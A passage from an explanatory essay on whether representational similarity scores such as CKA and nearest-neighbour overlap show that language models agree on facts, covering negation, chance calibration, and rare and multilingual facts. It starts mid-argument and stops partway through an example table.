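- The statement disappears from the lists of its old neighbours. A thousand lists of ten have 10,000 places, so a typical statement occupies ten of them. Ten lists lose a tenth of their overlap each, which costs another 0.001.
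- In its new position, the statement pushes an old neighbour off about ten further lists, for another 0.001.

The score therefore falls from 1 to no lower than about 0.997. A statement that appears on hundreds of lists could lower the score further, but a rare or obscure fact probably isn't near that many other statements.

This is how much the score drops if the statement moves to an entirely different neighbourhood, but changing its truth value may move it much less. In the example with 100 features, a statement whose truth value alone changes has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its old position, and its list of nearest neighbours may not change.

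Two models can get a perfect neighbour score even if they represent different statements as true. Suppose a test set has eleven statements on each of 100 subjects, and both models place statements on the same subject closer together than statements on different subjects. In both models, the ten nearest neighbours of any statement are then the other ten statements on its subject, so the score is exactly 1, whichever of the 1,100 statements each model represents as true.

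### How close a statement lies to its negation

Negation is a good test of whether real representations group statements by subject in this way, because a statement and its negation share a subject and almost all their words but have opposite truth values.

The most direct measurements are of text-embedding models, which turn a sentence into one list of numbers for use in search. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took pairs of English sentences that people had rated for similarity and used software to negate the first sentence of each pair. Cao then checked whether the embedding of the original sentence was closer to that of its negation or that of its partner. The negation was closer in 99.27% of cases, averaged over the models, when people had rated the partner as dissimilar, and in 51.57% when they had rated it as roughly similar. The partner was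 usually closer only when people had rated it as very similar (77.25% of cases).

One of Cao's examples is the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". In eight of nine models, its embedding was closer to its negation's than to that of "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which human raters had scored 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. In the ninth model, the two were equally close. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes an odder case with the sentence encoder SONAR. Two long sentences about research grants, identical except that one had "may very well be" where the other had "may be", had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

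*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to the way encoders learn the meanings of words from the words around them, since a sentence and its negation tend to appear in similar contexts. The same should apply to competing accounts of one event, such as "the police fired first" and "the protesters fired first", although none of these measurements tested such pairs.

Suppose a test set contains both "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", and the two sentences lie close together in each of two models. If the second model represents the negated version as the true one, the two sentences might at most swap places. They would still be neighbours, and most other statements would have both or neither nearby, so the neighbour score would hardly change.

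A readout may be able to use even a small difference between the representations of a statement and its negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text encoder of a vision-language model, which places captions and pictures in a common space. Adding "not" to a concept shifted its representation by 31% of the representation's length, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between "X" and "not X" if the vectors keep their length. The shifts for different concepts pointed in broadly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. Cao improved the embeddings' handling of negation without retraining the models, just by giving more weight to the columns that distinguished negations from paraphrases. In both cases, the embeddings encoded negation, but too weakly for it to dominate overall similarity.

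Training also affects how well an encoder separates affirmative captions from negated ones. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) compared the two in several encoders. Their representations overlapped in CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. A text-only sentence encoder separated them cleanly, with one axis for the object and another for negation.

These are all encoders for comparing texts or matching texts with pictures, so the percentages may not apply to the middle layers of a chatbot. A negated sentence is also not necessarily false, since "Paris is not in Japan" is true. It still seems likely to hold in chatbots that subject matter can outweigh a difference in truth value, and anyone who uses a neighbour score as evidence about facts should check whether this happens with their own models and statements.

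In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight language models incomplete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the probabilities of one right and one wrong continuation. The right continuation was more probable for 92% to 97% of the sentences without a negation but for only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, about what guessing would achieve. Even so, adding the negation shifted the relative probabilities in the right direction 95% to 98% of the time.

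The cause was largely in the later layers, where some components promoted whatever usually goes with the words in the sentence. When the researchers stopped the later layers from drawing on earlier words, starting from the layer that worked best for each model, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%. In the two models they traced in detail, the middle layers built a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promoted liquids and solids. Two models could therefore have similar middle layers and still give different answers because their later layers differ.

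### Similar representations with different functions

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that a network's hidden representation and its function can each change without the other. They study a two-layer linear network. The first layer multiplies the input *x* by a matrix of weights $W_1$ to give the hidden representation, and the second multiplies the result by $W_2$ to give the output. For any invertible matrix *Q*, we can replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The output stays the same because *Q* and its inverse cancel, but the hidden representation can be very different. Changing $W_2$ alone changes the output without affecting the hidden representation.

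Toy models A and B have a CKA of 0.65, but suitable readouts give them identical verdicts on every statement. Two copies of model A have identical representations, but they give opposite verdicts if one has readout weights (0, 1) and the other has (0, −1).

Braun and colleagues show that a network can give the same answers with very different hidden representations. In one demonstration, a network sorts items into a hierarchy without error, while its hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until its representations of 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

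Nobody expects a language model trained in the usual way to have elephants in it, and Braun and colleagues ask what keeps networks away from such solutions. Accuracy on new data does not, according to their proofs, and nor does robustness to noise in the inputs. Both are compatible with almost arbitrary hidden representations. Robustness to noise in the weights is different. If small random errors affect both layers, the expected loss depends on

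$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2,$$

where here the columns of *X* are the inputs to the network. Only solutions that make this sum as small as possible are optimal, and they all have the same table of pairwise similarities, which the training data determine. In simulations with nonlinear networks, adding idle neurons or rescaling existing ones left the output unchanged but made the network lose accuracy faster when the weights were noisy.

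Training methods that favour small weights also favour this restricted set of solutions, which may explain why researchers find similar representations in networks trained on the same task. Braun and colleagues regard this as a tendency of particular training methods, so researchers have to justify assuming it before they treat similar representations as evidence of similar function.

Even for the restricted solutions, hidden similarities don't show which statements a network labels true. In the formula that Braun and colleagues derive, these similarities depend on the training targets only through the inner products between them. If one network is trained to output +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and another is trained to do the opposite, the product of any two targets is the same in both cases. The two networks therefore have identical hidden similarities and a CKA of 1.

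### When similarity does guarantee function

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove something that sounds like the opposite: representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, though not necessary. The apparent conflict comes from the definitions. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ functionally similar for a task *Y* if each contains all the information about *Y* that the other does:

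$$I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)=I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2)=0 .$$

Here $I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)$ is the information about *Y* that $Z_2$ adds to $Z_1$. Representational similarity is the same condition with the input in place of *Y*. If two representations contain the same information about the input, they contain the same information about anything computable from the input, including whether a statement is true. The reverse doesn't hold, because two models can keep everything relevant to a task but discard different irrelevant details.

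Almudévar and Ortega say in a footnote that "similar" in this theorem means exactly equivalent. A CKA of 0.99 does not meet that condition, and in the example with 100 features it occurred with no agreement at all on the truth target. The theorem also concerns what ideal readouts could extract, and Almudévar and Ortega state that the outputs of actual readouts may differ. The two copies of model A with opposite weights have identical representations, so they meet the theorem's condition, and an ideal readout could recover the truth labels from either. They still give opposite verdicts, as Braun and colleagues' result allows.

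Applying the information condition to a fixed list of statements raises another problem. If a model gives every statement a different list of numbers, a decoder with no limits on its power could identify the statement from its list. The representation therefore contains all the information about the input, even if the model has learned nothing. A network with random weights could meet the condition, as long as it gave each statement a different representation.

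Almudévar and Ortega avoid this by also defining a stricter version, which counts only the information that a chosen family of readouts or maps can use. For example, two representations are equivalent under linear maps if such maps can reconstruct each from the other without loss. The guarantee still holds for any family in which applying two maps in sequence gives another map in the family. But someone has to choose the family, and representations that look different when we allow only rotations may look the same when we allow any linear map.

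Almudévar and Ortega tested how representational similarity relates to function when the similarity is imperfect, using 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image-recognition models. To measure function, they stitched pairs of models together in both directions and compared the accuracy with that of the unmodified models. As representational similarity approached 1, the chance of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy approached certainty, but many pairs with low representational similarity also kept that much. CKA closely tracked their own measure of similarity in the simplest networks (*R*² = 0.937), though they treat CKA as a proxy to which the theorem doesn't directly apply.

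These experiments are good evidence that very similar representations usually support similar overall performance. They are weaker evidence about single facts, because a model can lose up to 5% of its accuracy and still count as functionally similar, and two models with equal accuracy can get different items right. The experiments also included no language models and no Transformers. One finding does suggest that models are more likely to differ on fine distinctions than on broad ones. Almudévar and Ortega compared models on images with 100 fine categories grouped into 20 broad ones, and the models were almost always at least as similar on the broad categories as on the fine ones. They also prove that equivalence on a fine task guarantees equivalence on any coarser version of it, but not the other way round. By analogy, two models could carry equivalent information about which statements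 concern Australian cities but different information about which city is the capital.

### Similar outputs with different representations

If high similarity doesn't guarantee the same answers, do the same answers at least guarantee high similarity? Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that they don't. Their result covers models that choose an output *y* for an input *x* with probability

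$$p(y\mid x)\propto \exp\!\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right),$$

where *f*(*x*) is the final representation of the input and *g*(*y*) is a list of numbers that the model keeps for each possible output. Most language models choose their next token in this way.

If two such models have exactly the same output probabilities for every input, and their representations vary enough to fill the available space, then an invertible linear map connects their final representations. CKA can still be below 1, because the map may stretch some directions more than others. If the probabilities are only very close, such a map is not guaranteed.

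The proof constructs two models. In the first, the output vectors *g*(*y*) are arranged like the spokes of a wheel, and the representation of each input lies close to the spoke for its right answer. The second model has the same spokes in a different order, and each representation moves with its spoke. Inputs that were neighbours in the first model may be far apart in the second, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other, but both models still give the highest probability to the same answer for each input. Lengthening all the spokes leaves the representations where they are and raises the probability each model gives its top answer. The probabilities of all the other answers shrink towards zero, and the difference between the two models' probabilities shrinks with them.

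When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the spokes from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' outputs, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the average canonical correlation between the models' representations never rose above 0.001. This correlation is unaffected by linear maps and would be 1 for equivalent models.

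Something similar can happen without deliberate construction. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, using two-dimensional representations so that they could plot them. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The two models had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This example shows that equally good models can have different representations. It does not reproduce the theorem's more extreme case, because the models' outputs were not especially close, with a divergence of about 1.1. In separate tests on artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs and more similar representations, which fits the idea that large models are more alike.

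Nielsen and colleagues expect the same gap in language models, where often only a few next tokens are plausible. Suppose two models both give "Canberra" a probability of 99.9% as Australia's capital, but one rates Sydney far more likely than Reykjavik and the other rates them equally likely. This difference barely affects the divergence between the models' outputs, but it can have a large effect on their representations. A low similarity score would not then be evidence that the models disagree about the capital.

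Nielsen and colleagues needed a stricter distance between outputs to get a guarantee. Their distance compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so unlikely answers count as well as likely ones. If this distance is at most *ε* and some technical conditions hold, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale where 0 means equivalent, is at most 2*Mε*, where *M* is the width of the representation. For a language model with a width of 4,096, the bound is informative only if *ε* is below about 0.00012. The image classifiers' representations were only two numbers wide, but their outputs were still not close enough for the bound to apply.

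## Correcting a score for chance and model size

Two unrelated sets of representations rarely have a similarity score of 0, so we need to know what they would score by chance before calling a score high or low. The toy models A and B have a CKA of 0.65 on four statements. To estimate the chance score, we can reorder model B's rows so that, for example, its row for "Paris is in France" is paired with model A's row for a different statement. Four rows have 24 possible orders, including the correct one. The average CKA over all 24 is 0.54, and eight of the wrong orders score higher than the correct one, at 0.87 or 0.98. The two models agree perfectly on topic and truth, but a CKA of 0.65 on four statements is not evidence of that agreement.

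### Why unrelated representations score above zero

Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA over all the ways of reordering one model's rows:

$$\text{chance CKA}=\frac{\sqrt{d_A\,d_B}}{n-1}.$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two models' representations, roughly the number of directions in which each varies a lot. If a model's variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, its effective dimension is 100. If one direction dominates, its effective dimension is close to 1. The toy models have effective dimensions of 1.47 and 1.8, which gives √(1.47 × 1.8) / 3, or 0.54.

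Wide models have room for more such directions, so they tend to score higher by chance on the same inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, demonstrates this by feeding the same inputs through two unrelated random networks. CKA rose as the networks got wider. Width also inflates the score when models do share a signal. Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove that, in a simple statistical model with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the shared signal is.

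For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance score is *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the width of the representations. With *k* = 10 neighbours and *n* = 1,024 inputs, that is 0.0098. The highest score Huh and colleagues found between language and vision models was 0.16, which looks low on a scale from 0 to 1 but is about 16 times the chance score for a single pair of layers.

### Calibrating by shuffling

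Real test sets have far too many orders to try them all, so Gröger and colleagues use a random sample. Their method works with any similarity score:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's table and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times. The shuffled scores form the null distribution, which shows what the score looks like when the pairing means nothing.
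3. Sort the correct score and the shuffled scores together, and find the threshold *τ* that at most 5% of them exceed. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Rescale the correct score *s* so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Shuffling breaks the correspondence between two models' representations without changing the representations themselves. After correction, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55 becomes 0.11, while a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.26. The pair of models with the lower raw score therefore has more agreement beyond chance.

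A score taken from the best-matching pair of layers needs a further correction. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 scores will be above average even if the models are unrelated. The shuffled scores therefore have to go through the same selection. In each round, the researcher applies one shuffle to every layer of one model, computes the score for all the layer pairs and keeps the highest. These maxima form the null distribution. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the best result is not enough. In simulations with unrelated representations, Gröger and colleagues found that this score still rose with the number of layers.

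### Which trends survive calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to the evidence for the original convergence hypothesis, using 12 language models, 17 vision models and 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions. They measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
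| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation; fewer models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in the neighbour scores barely changed after calibration. The trend in linear CKA weakened a lot, but a correlation of 0.45 remained. All 204 pairs of models still scored above chance on both kinds of measure. Calibration therefore weakened the evidence that more capable models are more alike, but left intact the evidence that models are somewhat alike.

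Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on how close neighbouring inputs are. They used a version of CKA in which similarity falls off steeply with distance, so that only very close pairs of inputs count. At the steepest setting, raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were near 0 and, for most pairs of models, indistinguishable from chance. They conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

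### What happens with a million inputs

An input's nearest neighbour in a small set may not be very similar to it. Among 1,024 captions, the closest match to a caption about a particular car might be about a different vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With a million candidates, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.50 to 0.76 in the language model.

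The language model and the vision model agreed less on neighbours as the neighbours became closer matches. At *k* = 1, the score fell from 0.058 to around 0.001. At *k* = 10, it was 0.008 with 15 million candidates from another dataset, compared with 0.135 in the original set. For example, the nearest neighbour of a car might be another car photographed from the same angle in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

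Chance doesn't explain this fall. Two random choices of ten neighbours from 15 million overlap by less than one part in a million on average, so a score of 0.008 is thousands of times higher than chance. Yet more than 99% of the neighbours differ, so a score can be highly significant and still reflect very little agreement.

When Koepke and colleagues kept *k* at 1% of the candidates as the collection grew, the score stayed about the same. One percent of a million is 10,000 neighbours, enough to cover a broad category. They conclude that language and vision models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. They also point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, so the agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local is coarse too. Similarly, with a million candidates, the link between the score and language-model capability disappears at *k* = 10 and returns when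 *k* is 1% of the candidates.

Comparing two language models is a better guide to shared facts than comparing a language model with a vision model, and the language models agreed much more. Versions of OpenLLaMA with 3 and 13 billion parameters picked the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of the inputs, however large the collection. In another test, six language models from different families read descriptions of photographs, and their rankings of the distances between photographs of the same kind of object correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The collapse in agreement between language and vision models therefore gives no reason to expect the same between two language models. But the two OpenLLaMA models, though from one family, still disagreed on the nearest neighbour about 40% of the time, and these tests used captions and descriptions rather than competing claims about one fact.

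### The dispute over what converges

Unlike CKA, neighbour scores use only nearby inputs and ignore exact distances. Either difference could explain why calibration affects the trends in the two measures differently. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues try to separate the effects of these two differences.

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length. Counting the links that two models' trees share gives a score that covers all the inputs but doesn't require the link lengths to match. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and larger models generally scored higher.

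You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared link, or a shared neighbour, when the two models put it at different distances. Under the mildest weighting, a 10% difference in distance reduces a link's weight to 0.91, and the calibrated scores kept 83% to 86% of their value. Under the next mildest, the same difference reduces the weight to 0.39, and the scores kept 35% to 39%. A stricter weighting always lowers the score, so the drop alone is weak evidence that models disagree about distances. But the increase in scores with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both nearby and across the whole set, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

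Shi and colleagues dispute this in a paper from October 2026. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and in their measurements these links made up about 88% of those that two models shared. The tree score therefore measures mostly the same thing as the neighbour score at *k* = 1, and offers little separate evidence of convergence across the whole set.

Their objection to Gröger and colleagues concerns the search for the best layers. The chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer, and the layers with the highest chance level determine the threshold for the maximum score, even if the models match best at other layers. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.40. The maximum is 0.50 and the threshold is about 0.40, so the calibrated score is 0.17. Calibrated on its own, the first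 pair would have scored about 0.44.

Calibration can change a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between model size and the highest CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration, though Shi and colleagues compared only three sizes, too few for a significant result. They had not predicted that the trend would also reverse when they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum. The correlation vanished after calibration in a second family, BLOOMZ, but persisted in a third, Pythia. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibrated trends kept their direction in all four families they tested. They therefore regard convergence across the whole set as an open question.

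The neighbour trend isn't entirely reliable either. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each representation to the same length. When Shi and colleagues skipped this clipping, the trend in neighbour scores at the middle layers of BLOOMZ went from 0.84 to −0.92. It seems unwise to base a claim about facts on either side of this dispute while a routine preprocessing choice can reverse the result.

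Shi and colleagues agree with Koepke and colleagues about the size of the comparison set more than their wording suggests. They attribute the fall in neighbour scores at least partly to a change of scale, because ten neighbours cover a smaller region in a larger set. On sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs, scores at *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 were within 4% of each other whenever *k* was the same fraction of the set. Both papers treat a smaller fraction as a finer comparison and find that language and vision models agree less on finer comparisons. Testing whether two models agree on a particular fact, such as whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney, is also a fine comparison.

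### What a calibrated score leaves open about facts

Calibration tests whether the score depends on how the inputs are paired. Two models can pass this test by sorting statements into the same topics. In the earlier example with 1,000 statements and 100 features, two models with unrelated truth columns had a CKA of 0.99. The chance level was 0.10, so calibration left the score at about 0.99.

CKA can depend on even fewer directions in practice. Koepke and colleagues found that the three largest directions of variation accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA for one language model and one vision model.

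Gröger and colleagues note that when inputs come in groups, the shuffles should preserve the grouping. For facts, that could mean swapping statements only with others on the same subject, which gives a stricter test. The earlier test set with eleven statements on each of 100 subjects had a neighbour score of 1, against a chance level of 0.009 under ordinary shuffling. But every shuffle within subjects also gives 1, so the score is no evidence of agreement on anything more specific than the subject.

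If real models score above this stricter null, they agree on some of the differences between statements about the same subject. Those differences could be in wording, length or truth, and we still couldn't identify from the score which propositions the agreement covers.

### What a report needs to state

A CKA of 0.6 on 201 statements is exactly the chance level if both models have an effective dimension of 120. If both have an effective dimension of 20, chance is 0.1 and the same score shows substantial agreement. Anyone who wants to use a score as evidence should therefore look for these details:

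- **Inputs:** what they were and how many there were. A score on picture captions says little about how models represent disputed claims.
- **Layers:** which layers and token positions the researchers compared, and whether they chose them in advance. If they searched for the best pair, the shuffled scores need the same search.
- **Neighbours:** the value of *k* and the number of candidates, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 and ten out of a million test very different things.
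- **Preprocessing:** any clipping, centring or scaling.
- **Null:** what the researchers shuffled, how many times, and the resulting threshold, with the raw score alongside the calibrated one. Untrained models, which Usama and Chang use for comparison, are another possible baseline.
- **Reference pair:** the score of two closely related models on the same inputs. The 59% to 62% for the OpenLLaMA models gives a more realistic idea of a high neighbour score than the theoretical maximum of 1.

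## Choosing test statements: rare and culturally specific facts

Even a calibrated score covers only the statements in the test set. Two models could agree on a list of famous facts and disagree about a border dispute that nobody put on the list. Adding a few disputed statements makes little difference if the researcher then averages over the whole set. Suppose that 980 ordinary statements have an average agreement of 0.9 and 20 contested ones have an average of 0.2. The overall mean is

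$$\frac{980\times 0.9+20\times 0.2}{1000}=0.886.$$

Suppose two models average 0.9 agreement on 980 statements and 0.2 on 20 contested ones, which gives an overall mean of 0.886. The mean would be 0.9 if the models agreed on the contested statements as well as on the rest, and 0.882 if they didn't agree on them at all. The mean alone doesn't show whether the models disagree strongly on 20 statements or very slightly on all 1,000. With 500 statements of each kind, the same models would have a mean of 0.55. Mutual nearest neighbours averages over statements in this way. CKA doesn't, but one statement has very little effect on it either.

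### Scoring agreement statement by statement

A score for each statement would avoid this problem. Each statement's share of the neighbour score is one candidate, but it depends on which other statements are in the set. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, propose a score that doesn't depend on the other statements being scored. They first bring a whole group of models into one shared space:

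1. Run the same training sentences through every model, and pad the narrower tables with zeros so that all have the same width.
2. Average the tables to get a first template.
3. Rotate or reflect each model's table until it lies as close as possible to the template, then average the rotated tables to get a new template. Repeat until the template stops changing.

Each model *p* now has a fixed rotation $T_p$. For a new sentence *j*, the score is the average cosine similarity between the rotated representations, over all pairs of the *N* models:

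$$S_j=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{p\neq q}\cos\left(y_{pj}T_p,\;y_{qj}T_q\right).$$

Saha and colleagues tried this on 12 open-weight language models from the OpenLLaMA, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, using six-word English sentences. To check the alignment, they took a sentence's representation in one model and looked for the closest representation among 300 new sentences in another. The closest match was the same sentence 55% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.3% by chance.

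The sentences with the highest scores described everyday scenes, such as someone sitting in a chair. Technical and biomedical statements, sentence fragments and search-engine spam had the lowest scores. The strongest factor was predictability, measured by the probability that the language model GPT-2 XL gives the sentence. Its partial correlation with the score was 0.19 after accounting for the sentence's other properties, a weak relationship that explains under 4% of the remaining variation. How common a sentence seemed to people had almost no separate effect (0.04), and sentences that people found more plausible scored slightly lower (−0.13).

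These results suggest that a statement about an obscure treaty could score low only because its wording is unusual. They don't show whether the models have learned the same facts, because Saha and colleagues didn't ask the language models any questions or label the sentences true or false. In a parallel test on images, scores were higher when more models gave an image the same label, whether or not the label was right, so a score may be high even when the models are wrong in the same way.

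The scores also depend on the inputs used to train the alignment. When the researchers left all bird pictures out of the alignment step, the scores for new bird pictures were largely unrelated to the scores with birds included. If the same holds for text, an alignment trained on everyday sentences could give unreliable scores for statements about Transylvanian history. The training sentences should therefore include other statements of the kind being tested.

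### How rarity affects recall and representation

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) is the standard early study of rare facts. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents and over 55% of those with 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a smaller model twice, once on the full data and once without the documents relevant to selected questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many relevant documents in the full data.

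One study found that independently collected English training sets tend to cover the same facts well and the same facts badly. The rank correlations between their document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Two models trained on different English corpora may therefore lack many of the same facts.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked models to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and others with fewer than 50, and checked the references against databases. For 16 models with known sizes, the formula

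$$\text{quality}=\sigma(\alpha\log_{10}P+\beta\log_{10}S+\gamma)$$

explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The curve is steepest in the middle, so a large and a small model should differ most on moderately rare topics. Both will do well on very common topics and badly on very obscure ones. A test set drawn entirely from either extreme would make the two models look more alike than they are. Academic references are an unusual kind of fact, though, and the constants may not carry over to others.

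Frequency also affects how a model represents a fact. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for a single linear map from subject to answer in the model's representations for each of several relations, such as "musician plays instrument". They tested each map by using it to edit the subject's representation, for example to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The more often a relation's subjects and answers appeared together in training, the more often these edits worked (*r* = 0.82). Edits worked over 90% of the time once a relation's pairs had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

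A model can still answer correctly without such a map. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star 84% of the time, but edits worked in only 44% of cases. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. So two models could both answer correctly that Arcturus is in Boötes, while a linear readout finds the fact in only one of them. A low similarity score on rare facts may therefore reflect a difference in how the models represent them, and finding out requires checking the models' answers.

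Each fact needs more than one question, because large models now store many rare facts that they fail to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer all four questions about it, two in each direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Who played their first gig there?").

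Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Kandpal and colleagues had extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts accurately. That now looks too pessimistic, although the two studies used different questions, and even facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages are more prominent than much local knowledge.

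A model can also use how often a name appears as a shortcut. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that countries with more mentions in a training corpus tend to be larger (*r* = 0.62). Two models could agree that France is larger than Belgium only because both have seen France's name more often. "Kazakhstan is larger than France" is a better test statement, since the shortcut probably gives the wrong answer.

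### Facts documented mainly in one language

Many culturally specific facts are rare in English but common in another language. To study such facts in *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and Malkin (2025) chose Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, wrote questions about them and translated the questions into the other 11. Even the best of the eight models they tested struggled to transfer this knowledge to the other languages, including facts it could recall in the original language.

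A model's training data might include the fact in the second language outside Wikipedia. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controls for this by removing the Persian training text that mentions the people or things the facts are about. Of the facts the model got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian, compared with an estimated floor of 26%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, found that a fact's frequency in the training data largely explains whether a model recalls it, whatever the language. They followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of OLMo-7B. By the end of training, the probability of recalling a fact correlated strongly with the logarithm of its frequency (*r* = 0.93). Some facts that were rare in a language still carried over from English. These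 mostly involved names, and languages in the Latin alphabet seemed to benefit most.

These studies compare one model with itself, but they also matter for comparing two models. If both learned a fact about Iran from English text, they may agree in English and disagree in Persian. If one learned it from Persian text and the other's training data didn't include it, an English test may miss the difference.

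*MSQA* (2026) comes closer to a comparison between models. It contains 1,064 questions written from local sources in several languages, and an audit found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. On the French questions, CroissantLLM, which was trained with a focus on French, scored 13.1, while Qwen3-1.7B, a general multilingual model of about the same size, scored 3.6. This fits the idea that local training data matter more than fluency, but it is only suggestive because the two models also differ in other ways.

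A comparison should use both the local language and English, because studies disagree about which gets better answers. Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models often did best on questions about a country when asked in English. More recent work tends to find the reverse. Models generally answered the questions in *MultiLoKo* (2025), which were written locally in 31 languages, better in the original language than in English translation. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found the same for GPT and Gemini models in every language it tested.

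### Ignorance and conflicting belief

Qwen's low score on French questions looks like ignorance, since nothing suggests that it has a different view of French culture. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found a pattern that looks more like disagreement. It compared the answers in each language with the consensus across all models and languages. Answers in every language almost fully agreed with this consensus on Ottoman rule and on the Holocaust in Romania. But agreement in Russian was only 0.15 on a statement about the communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu and 0.31 on whether Romanians descend from the Roman-era population of the area. In Hungarian, it was 0.38 on the population history of Transylvania, which once belonged to Hungary.

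A model that guesses will also depart from the consensus, but on a yes-or-no question it should still match the consensus about half the time. The figure of 0.15 therefore suggests that the models were giving the opposite answer. The figures of 0.31 and 0.38 are weaker evidence of this.

Asking the same question many times helps to separate the two. Suppose that three models each answer "Who invented the radio?" 20 times, in varied wordings:

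| Model | Marconi | Popov | Tesla | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

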